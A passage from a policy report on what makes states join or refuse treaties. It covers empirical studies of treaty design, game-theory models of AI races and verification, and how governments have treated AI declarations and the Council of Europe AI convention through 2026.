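But much of the change came before states accepted the obligation. About four years beforehand, the share of future members that restricted payments dropped from 70 to 31 per cent. The Fund generally urged states to accept only after they had cut their restrictions. Von Stein then estimated the decisions to accept and to restrict together, to allow for unmeasured causes of both, such as a government's belief in liberal economics. The treaty's effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a state lifted its restrictions and almost vanished after that. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the earlier estimate to selection.

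Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argue that a treaty can both select willing governments and constrain them. Ratifying takes political effort, so mostly willing governments do it, and they then risk their reputation if they break their word. Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein had changed several parts of the analysis at once. When they held the other changes fixed, allowing for selection reduced the estimated effect only from about 14 points to 10 in the first year. One variable in her model also identified members almost perfectly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable. When they compared members with similar non-members, they got an effect close to the original one.

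That comparison can match states only on measured characteristics, and von Stein's argument was about unmeasured ones. The size of the effect therefore remains disputed, though both sides accept that states do not join at random. The dispute also concerns a single article that the Fund screened states for, and few treaties have an institution that does this.

States that already intend to comply with a treaty are more likely to join it, so getting a reluctant state to join may change its conduct less than the good behaviour of existing members suggests. Syria, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of air strikes and held back some of its chemicals.

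### Demanding terms and the number of members

Many scholars think that deeper treaties attract fewer members. A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 211 environmental treaties open to all states. The researchers counted each treaty's ratifications by 2006, adjusted for how long it had been open, and recorded whether it contained features such as numerical targets or monitoring.

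*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) focuses mainly on exit clauses but also measures how demanding a treaty is. It models which of 619 environmental agreements, many of them regional, each state signed between 2004 and 2014. The results are odds, which exaggerate differences in probability when signing is common, so the two columns below can be compared in direction but not in size.

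| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications of 211 treaties | Odds of signing, 619 treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental duties | 30% fewer if there are numerical targets | 3.4 times higher for each step on a four-level scale |
| Monitoring | No clear effect | Not measured separately |
| Enforcement | No clear effect | 85% lower |
| Authority for an international body | 34% fewer if the treaty has its own secretariat | 42% lower for each step on a four-level scale |
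| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Not measured separately |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more | Not measured |

The two studies seem to disagree about enforcement because they counted different things. Bernauer and colleagues counted any enforcement provision, and they concede that most of those in environmental treaties may be little more than nominal. Peacock and colleagues counted only provisions for sanctions or revocation of the treaty in response to a breach. Governments probably don't mind enforcement provisions that they expect nobody to use, and avoid those that could hurt them.

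The results on duties differ for a similar reason. A treaty can impose substantial but general duties and still attract members, perhaps because it deals with a problem they care about. A numerical target makes failure easy to see. In both studies, states are wary of treaties that give authority to a new body. Bernauer and colleagues had expected secretariats to attract members by offering advice. To explain why they didn't, they suggest that treaties with their own secretariats have more ambitious agendas.

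Spilker and Koubi, who both worked on the 2013 study, later followed 162 countries' decisions on 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000. This more detailed design let them account for differences between countries as well as between treaties. They found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. Their definition of hardness includes dispute settlement procedures, which were associated with more ratifications in the earlier study, so the evidence on that feature is unsettled. Together, the three studies support the claim that some kinds of depth reduce membership but monitoring alone does not seem to, which is weaker than the usual claim.

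The estimate for aid needs the most caution. An increase of 648 per cent would take a treaty with 30 members to 224, more than there are states in the world. The more likely explanation is that negotiators offer aid when they want every state to join, and such treaties would have attracted many members anyway. Aid probably does help, though by much less than the estimate implies. China and India, for example, joined the ozone treaty after its members set up a fund.

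Treaty design also explains only part of membership. The model of Bernauer and colleagues predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for the main treaty on pollution from ships, which had 26. Studies of finished treaties leave out every problem on which governments never agreed on a text. If the most demanding proposals failed in negotiation, these studies would understate how much depth reduces membership.

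### Exit clauses

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that 70 per cent let members withdraw, while 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a member set aside a duty for a time without leaving. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and includes agreements between only two states, so it gives a better picture of ordinary treaties than any list of famous ones. These figures describe the terms of treaties and don't explain why states join them.

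In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied 86 agreements and found that departing members had to give longer notice where members had more reason to cheat. This makes sense if the main worry is that another member will leave suddenly, because a long notice period gives the others time to react. A state may therefore find a treaty more attractive when leaving it is hard.

Peacock and colleagues tested this claim. Of their 619 agreements, about a third required exactly twelve months' notice of withdrawal, just over a quarter required less, and only about 2 per cent, or roughly a dozen, required more. Compared with twelve months, a longer period raised the odds that a state would sign more than tenfold, and a shorter one lowered them by more than 80 per cent. The result for longer periods is a poor basis for writing strict exit rules into a treaty, because it rests on so few agreements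 and reversed when the researchers ran the model on 1994 to 2004.

Their other findings on flexibility held up better. Some terms loosen the duties of states that stay in, such as a right to make reservations. Each step up a four-level scale of such terms roughly doubled the odds of signing. That fits the UN cybercrime treaty, whose first three members all attached conditions when they ratified. States also favoured notice periods they had accepted before. A state that had signed four treaties with the same period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one. The researchers suspect that legal advisers trust familiar wording, which would matter more for routine clauses than for deciding whether to give up a weapon.

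None of this shows that an easy exit would have brought in any particular holdout. India objected to the nuclear test ban's entry-into-force rule, not to the difficulty of leaving, and the treaty already allowed withdrawal on six months' notice.

### Neighbours and domestic politics

States often join treaties after their neighbours do. In *Why Commit?*, Simmons used global data on the six main UN human rights treaties and found the strongest evidence for external socialization, her term for governments taking on commitments under the influence of other states. She found little sign that new democracies join to bind their successors, a common explanation for the European human rights system.

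Environmental treaties show some of the same pattern. In the model of Peacock and colleagues, each additional tie through shared membership to a state in the same region raised the odds of signing by 1.6 per cent, and the odds were about 40 per cent higher for a treaty with nine members than for one with four. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (2019) estimates which states influence which others. Its model implies that American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changed Russia's probability of joining it and Brazil's probability of joining the landmine ban. In the model, one state's ratification can also make another's less likely.

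Imitation among states is hard to tell apart from similar responses to shared circumstances. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced together that they should leave the Ottawa Convention, and researchers using a statistical model might count this as influence. But all four also face a threat from Russia, and each might have left without the others. Researchers can control for threat or trade, but neighbours have much in common that no dataset records.

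The evidence on domestic procedure is firmer. Spilker and Koubi found that countries are less likely to ratify environmental treaties when the legislature must approve them by a supermajority, as the US Senate must. Haftel and Thompson found a similar pattern for investment treaties. Simmons found that governments in common-law countries, where judges' decisions make law, tend to resist human rights treaties. A likely reason is that judges there can build on a treaty in ways the government cannot easily reverse.

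The US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty and rejected the test ban under the same two-thirds rule, so procedure does not fully explain whether a state ratifies. Political hostility to a treaty matters more where a minority can block it, and in a study of ratification dates, the effects of hostility and procedure appear as a single delay.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A government might also refuse a treaty because it expects the treaty to fail. In 2022, Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects, pooling 224 quantitative studies of agreements among more than two countries. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises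 and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

Among the treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures did not help measurably. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms each time they have to satisfy another government.

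The review's title overstates the case against security treaties. Failing to measure an effect doesn't show that there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have had too little rigorous study. To compare such different outcomes, the reviewers converted each result into a statistic that reflects both its size and how clearly it differs from zero. A study of a rare event, such as building a nuclear weapon, will seldom give a clear result, even if the treaty has a large effect.

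*Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (2025) further supports the finding on trade. It combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. On average, membership was associated with about 23 per cent more trade between members and about 14 per cent more between members and non-members, so outsiders get a good part of the benefit without joining. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties restrict trade with non-members, which takes away much of that advantage.

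Enforcement is the feature most associated with treaties that work, but in the data of Peacock and colleagues it is also among the features that most reduce signing. Selection may partly explain both results. A treaty with real sanctions deters states that expect to break it, so its members would behave better than average even if nobody imposed a sanction. An effective treaty with few members can still be worth having, unless the states it deters are the ones whose conduct it was meant to change.

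### From human rights and the environment to strategic technology

Far fewer treaties cover technologies that rivals want for military or economic advantage. The closest evidence comes from research on disarmament treaties, which agrees with the environmental results that strong obligations deter states from joining. But a handful of treaties supply most of the variation in such a dataset, and the end of the Cold War affected nearly all of them at once.

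States respond differently to breaches of human rights treaties and arms treaties. As Hathaway points out, no government would threaten to torture its citizens because another government had tortured its own. A government that breaks an arms treaty, however, can expect its rivals to rearm. This gives states a reason to comply that human rights treaties lack, and a reason to watch each other closely. Joining only for appearances is therefore riskier, so strategic treaties should have fewer insincere members and more open refusals. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* adds that most studies of joining concern UN human rights treaties, whose monitoring and enforcement are notoriously weak. These studies cannot show how governments would react to inspectors with real powers.

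Environmental treaties are a closer comparison, because states are tempted to let others bear the cost. Bernauer and colleagues found that agreements on global public goods, which benefit everyone whether they contribute or not, attracted about 45 per cent fewer ratifications than agreements on domestic ones. But a country that cuts pollution while its neighbour does not still has somewhat cleaner air, whereas a country that stops developing a weapon while its rival continues may end up worse off than if neither had stopped. The finding that states are more likely to join a treaty when others have joined may therefore not hold for strategic technology. If twenty small states join and the main rival does not, a great power has as much reason to stay out as before.

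Averages across all states are also a poor guide to great powers. Aid brings dozens of developing countries into treaties but gives the United States or China little reason to join. Peacock and colleagues tested whether powerful states sign less often, but the margin of error was larger than their estimate, so the data are compatible with great powers being either much more or much less willing to sign than other states. Studying more treaties would not help much, because there are so few great powers.

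The findings on domestic procedure should apply best to AI agreements, since a two-thirds vote is the same obstacle whatever the treaty is about. Giving authority to an international body will probably deter states from joining too, and may deter them more if the body would see military or commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because nearly every state has accepted its inspectors, but most of those states had no chemical weapons to give up.

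## Models of when joining pays

There are too few great powers to predict statistically how they would treat a strategic treaty, but game theorists can model their choices. The models rest on assumed gains and losses, so knowing which assumption a result depends on matters as much as knowing the result.

States are free to stay out of a treaty, so it can last only if membership serves its members' own interests. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) calculates how many members such a treaty can have.

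### Why membership can stop at three

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain themselves, for example by cutting pollution that drifts across all their borders. A state that does so loses 10 and gives all ten states, including itself, a benefit of 4 each. No state will do this alone, because it would lose 10 to gain 4. If all ten do it, each gains 40 and loses 10, ending up 30 ahead.

Some of the states now form a treaty, and its members decide together whether to restrain themselves. With two members, each would receive 8 and give up 10, a net loss of 2, so they would do nothing. With three, each would receive 12, a net gain of 2, so they would go ahead. A fourth state would net 6 by joining (16 minus 10) but 12 by staying out, because it would benefit from the three members' restraint without restraining itself. It therefore stays out, and so do the other six.

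None of the three members leaves either. If one did, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing to restrain themselves, so they would stop, and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to zero. Membership therefore stays at three. The members gain 2 each and the seven outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 90, compared with 300 if all ten restrained themselves.

The general rule for problems of this kind is that membership equals the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. Here that ratio is 2.5, so three states join. One of the formulas in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* also gives an agreement of three countries, but the number depends on the payoffs. If restraint cost 38 instead of 10, all ten states would join, because if one left, the other nine would each lose 2 by continuing and so would end the treaty. But each state would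 then gain only 2 from full membership, or 20 in total.

Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can keep nearly all the world's states as members only when the total gain from cooperating is small. Two earlier models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) gave a similar result, with treaties achieving little when many countries share the resource.

Every UN member belongs to the ozone treaty, and it has worked. Barrett argues that it is not a counterexample, because industrial countries gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals, compared with the cost, that each would have banned them on its own. The treaty therefore added little among those countries. Its harder task was to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to them.

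In the model, two states can always sustain full cooperation, but three sometimes cannot. This is mildly encouraging for a frontier AI agreement, where a couple of states may account for most of the problem. However, the model applies to benefits that everyone shares, such as clean air. A state that stays out of an arms treaty benefits from its rivals' restraint and also gains an advantage over them, so it has a stronger reason to stay out than the ten-state example suggests.

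Barrett also separates refusing a treaty from breaking one. Under international law, states are expected to keep the treaties they join but are free not to join. Only three states join in the example, even though the model assumes that every member keeps its word. A treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do to the others is behave as if it had left.

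### Penalties and minimum membership

In the example, a state that joins loses 6 overall, because it gives up 10 and gets back only 4 from its own restraint. A penalty of 6 on every outsider cancels that loss.

| States restraining themselves | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to an outsider who pays a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 | 30 |
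| 10 | 30 | No outsiders | No outsiders |

When there are three members, an outsider that pays a penalty of 6 gets 6, and it would also get 6 as the fourth member. When there are nine members, it gets 30 either way. Joining is therefore as good as staying out, and the model assumes that a state joins if it loses nothing by doing so. With any larger penalty, joining is better at every stage, so all ten states join and gain 30 each.

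But the members must be willing to impose the penalty. The simplest threat is to stop restraining themselves unless everyone joins. If nine members carried it out, each would lose 26, so the tenth state can ignore the threat. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the members would still want to carry it out after meeting to reconsider, and he warns that the large penalties needed to deter holdouts may fail this test. Trade limits can pass it if they do the members little harm. In the ozone treaty, trade limits probably also helped to keep production from moving abroad, which gave members their own reason to apply them.

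A small group of members can also penalize outsiders less than a large group can. Suppose each member can inflict a penalty of 1 on each outsider. With three members, an outsider loses 3, which is less than the 6 it saves by staying out, so membership remains at three. With seven members, an outsider loses 7, so the last three states join.

A minimum-membership clause can get a treaty past the point where it would otherwise stall. If the treaty binds nobody until seven states have ratified, a government can ratify without fear of being one of two or three that bear the burden for everyone else. It also gains nothing by staying out while six others go ahead, since its payoff would be 18 either way, after the penalty for staying out.

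Most treaties end up with more members than their minimum participation clauses require. Barrett infers that these clauses usually help states coordinate and do less to deter free riders. Some treaties also need a minimum number of members to stay in force. FAO describes a plant protection agreement for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, signed by 22 countries, that ends automatically if its membership falls too low.

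A clause that requires every state to join deters holdouts only if the others would refuse to proceed without the missing one. In the ten-state example, the others would proceed anyway, because nine members do well on their own. The test-ban treaty's clause was a credible threat, because the nuclear powers would not bind themselves without one another.

Two recent proposals would use trade penalties to secure cooperation on AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats AI safety as a game in which each state gains by cutting corners, and proposes that democracies admit foreign AI services to their markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to win a mutual deal. In theory,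 either penalty would have to exceed what the outsider expects to gain by racing. A government that expects to gain military dominance might value it above any lost trade.

### Demanding treaties and different duties

The ten-state example has only one level of restraint, but real negotiators choose how much to demand. By the mid-1990s, a group of legal scholars and political scientists had concluded that enforcement matters little, because states mostly comply with treaties even though few treaties punish violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states had mostly chosen treaties that were easy to keep. They compared the scholars to a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after rehearsals are cut, but does not notice that the orchestras have switched to easier music.

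In their model, two states each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods and could agree to lower it. Each gains when the other lowers its tariff, and each is tempted to raise its own again. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. A punishment of two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even if the punishment were permanent, the states could sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures come from assumed payoffs, but the link between depth and punishment would hold wherever the temptation grows faster than the benefit.

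Downs and colleagues find some support for this in the history of arms control and trade. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and its successor let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither agreement demanded much or had strong enforcement. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic.

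Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the argument badly, since they required deep cuts and contained no provisions for enforcement. One of them cut long-range nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues discount these cases because the Soviet political system was collapsing, and its successor may have done most of what the treaties required anyway. That is a fair reply, but it also means that a change in what governments want can produce cuts that threats of punishment had not. In the statistical studies of environmental treaties, too, only some kinds of demanding terms are linked to reluctance to join.

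In a later paper the same three authors argued that treaties that start with a few committed members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If states vote on a single pollution limit, each reluctant state that joins raises the limit. If each state can have its own limit, a reluctant state can join with a looser one and leave the others' limits unchanged.

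His main example has five states. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty. If it includes all five states, total emissions fall to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts only to 1.34, but that is worth so much to the others that three of them agree to cut almost to zero. A treaty that leaves out the fifth state reduces total emissions less, to about 3.5.

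The fifth state would still be better off outside. It joins because Gilligan assumes that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty for the time being, which he acknowledges is a limitation. His model shows that a wide treaty need not be weak, but not how to get a reluctant state to join. Getting it to join still takes a penalty or a minimum-membership clause that the others would stick to. Giving states different duties can also lead some to refuse, as India did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

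### When the leader of an AI race would join

States in an AI race do not all face the same choice about joining a treaty, because one state is usually ahead and has the most to lose from an equal treaty. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this choice in *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are security devices built into AI chips that would let other states check how the owner uses the chips.

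Their condition for joining uses three numbers: how much the state values winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for an equal treaty; the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides; and the state's chance of winning if it races. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The state joins if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1.

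Suppose the leader values winning at 1.5, puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08, which is more than the treaty is worth, so the leader stays out. If it instead puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the leader joins. A rival with a 20 per cent chance of winning would join in both cases, since racing is worth less than 0.3 to it.

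In the first case, the leader would join only if its chance of winning were below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rival could also offer concessions. With these numbers, the concessions would have to make the treaty worth over 8 per cent more to the leader than an equal treaty.

Some of the inputs are better supported than others. The 10 per cent is roughly consistent with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise that figure because they ask about a world without coordination. The value of 1.5 is their own judgement, and they concede that 2 or more would make racing very tempting.

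The assumption that defeat by a rival is no better than catastrophe also favours the treaty. The paper acknowledges that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. If the leader valued coming second at 0.3, racing in the second case would be worth about 1.01 and the leader would stay out of the treaty.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Those who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is instead a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint if assured of the other's restraint, and races only if it expects the other to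 race.

In one illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that restrains itself alone gets 0. If a state expects its rival to hold back, it does better by holding back too, getting 10 instead of 2. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other.

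If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A state certain of its rival's restraint would then race anyway, because it would get 12 instead of the 10 from mutual restraint. Reassurance can be enough to stop a race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a treaty also needs a threat against states that race.

With the original payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to think the chance was better than even, so their conclusion depends on racing alone being worth very little.

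They defend that premise by accepting the assumption, made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that saw it coming might attack the data centres before the system was ready. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it would hold extreme power over their own country. A state that raced alone would have to avoid all three dangers.

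Katzke and Futerman also show how fear could lead a state to race without wanting to. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States holds back. If it regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, it races. A treaty that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

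Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### Dropping the assumptions

Most of these results assume that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker, that governments agree about the risks, and that each can see whether the others comply.

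The trust dilemma depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states want security more than dominance. They also count the concentration of power at home as a loss to the state, but it is a gain for the people who would hold that power. If those people make the decision, racing alone may be worth more to them than mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Conversely, a US president may want a treaty for all the reasons in the model, but just over a third of the Senate can still block it.

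In the ten-state example, states would cooperate more if they were less calculating. Membership stops at three because the model assumes that members always renegotiate when a punishment would hurt them. Barrett notes that without this assumption, states that kept their word could agree to restrain themselves only while everyone else did, and full cooperation would hold. If the tenth state knew that the nine members would each give up 26 to punish it for staying out, it would join.

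Disagreement about risk can turn mutual restraint into a race. Suppose one of the two states in the trust dilemma thinks the dangers are exaggerated and values racing alone at 12. It races whatever the other does. The worried state knows this and races too, because it prefers the 1 it gets when both race to the 0 it gets from restraining alone. Both get 1 instead of the 10 they would get from mutual restraint.

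Overconfidence can also keep states from joining a treaty. If two states each believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, racing seems worth 1.08 to each and neither joins, although they cannot both be right about their chances.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around perceived risk. A leader and a laggard each choose to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the prize, both pause. If they think it less serious, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the game is a trust dilemma in one range, and in another the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

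The model by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. They cite opinion polls and open letters signed by researchers to show that perceived risk is rising, but these are weak evidence of how the few officials who would decide see the risk.

Barrett's result that deterring departure also deters cheating no longer holds if compliance is hard to observe. A state that leaves openly loses the benefit of the others' restraint, but a state that cheats secretly keeps that benefit until it is caught. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the cheat's chance of winning depends on how quickly the other side detects the cheating. If detection is fast, that chance is close to 50 per cent, cheating is worth about 0.68 and the treaty holds. If detection is slow enough to raise the chance to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.08 and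 the treaty fails. Chips that blocked forbidden uses could make a failure worse, because a state that got around the block would face rivals still bound by it.

Even good monitoring may become insufficient as a pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind it, and assumes that the computing power each can use doubles every six months even while development stops. A secret programme by the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later, leaving the leader less time to respond.

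In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and on a scenario in which an unrestrained race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so they are more useful for showing what shortens or lengthens an agreement than for forecasting how long one would last. Throughout, it also remains a stable outcome for both states to race, so they could end up racing even when a treaty between them would have held.

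Monitoring has another drawback, which Gan leaves out. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expected this to matter less for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. But in Gan's description, companies serve customers and train stronger models on the same chips, so inspectors checking the training could also see much of the work for customers. A government that feared this exposure more than it valued mutual restraint would refuse the inspections, and therefore the treaty, even if it would otherwise gain from joining.

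## How states have behaved towards AI agreements so far

Governments have had few chances to accept or refuse binding rules on AI. Only one general AI treaty is open for signature, and it leaves out most of what a frontier AI agreement would cover. The rest of the record is summit declarations, speeches at the United Nations, an American-Chinese arrangement to warn each other of AI incidents, and the start of drafting on autonomous weapons. Most of these steps required little of governments, but they give some evidence of how governments weigh restraint against rivalry, which had to be assumed in the race models.

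### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. More governments helped draft it than had helped draft the Budapest Convention. The Council's 46 members worked with the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Australia. China and India did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022.

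The convention requires little of its parties. They must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to seek redress, and report periodically to a conference of the parties. Each state chooses how to do this in its own law, and there are no inspectors.

Two exclusions further limit the convention's duties. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A frontier AI agreement would have to deal with both national security and unreleased systems.

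Private companies were the hardest issue in the talks. American negotiators reportedly wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the duties in full, the European Union will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The same company could therefore face different duties in two states that belong to the treaty.

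The database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states of the Council. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three of the next four must come from members. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, so April 2027 at the earliest. Some published accounts nevertheless describe it as already in force.

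The number of signatories is low partly because the EU acts for all 27 of its members, so none of them has signed separately. Of the Council of Europe's 19 other members, 15 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

The Budapest Convention also needed five ratifications, and it took about 28 months to get them. The AI convention has been open for 27 months, and the Budapest Convention had four ratifications after the same time. The AI convention is slower, but four of the first five states to ratify the Budapest Convention in the early 2000s (Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania) are now in the European Union and would not ratify the AI convention on their own.

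Domestic legal work explains some of the remaining delay. The Swiss government announced in February 2025 that it would ratify, but gave its officials until the end of 2026 to prepare draft legislation for consultation. Other signatories may be waiting to see what their own AI laws will look like.

The light duties probably slow ratification too. The environmental studies suggest that some demanding terms deter states, but they do not show that states join undemanding treaties quickly. A party to the Budapest Convention gets help with evidence from more than 80 other states. A party to the AI convention gets no comparable service, and states that stay out lose no trade. Governments have little to object to in the AI convention, but a justice ministry with a long list of bills has little reason to put its ratification first.

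The United States signed on the first day, under the Biden administration, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in asking the Senate to approve the treaty. The absence of India and China shows almost nothing about their views, because states that did not negotiate the text can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the parties. The Council can issue invitations only once the treaty is in force.

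### What governments signed at AI summits

Declarations are easier to compare, because governments faced a new one almost every year. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Studying the risks of frontier AI together | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Identifying thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
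| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Responsible military use of AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |
| Finland and Norway's declaration, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Britain also refused to sign in Paris, for nearly the opposite reason to the Americans. A government spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the same summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Washington gave no formal reason for withholding its signature, but Vance's speech is a fair guide to its reasons.

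After refusing to sign in Paris, the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later, so the refusal was not the start of a general withdrawal from such texts. More than 80 governments endorsed the declaration, including those of China and Britain. It stressed access to AI for developing countries, which was India's priority as host, and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration evidently saw no conflict between this position and the declaration, so its signature is very weak evidence that it would accept anything binding.

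Finland and Norway led the most demanding of these texts. In it, 22 countries declared on 21 September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures that week, apparently in the same declaration. Neither the United States nor China supported it. Most European governments have no leading AI developer at home, so they would give up less under binding measures than the United States or China would.

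Six texts on different subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but the only two that both the United States and China signed called for joint study and voluntary cooperation. China's record is no more consistent than that of the United States, although China speaks far more warmly of international governance.

### The General Assembly in September 2026

The dispute over AI became public at the United Nations that month. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that proposals for international control of AI were a "globalist scheme" and that his government would have nothing to do with them. He said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg reports that Trump also compared people who warn about AI with people who had warned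 about global warming. Days earlier, Trump had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax".

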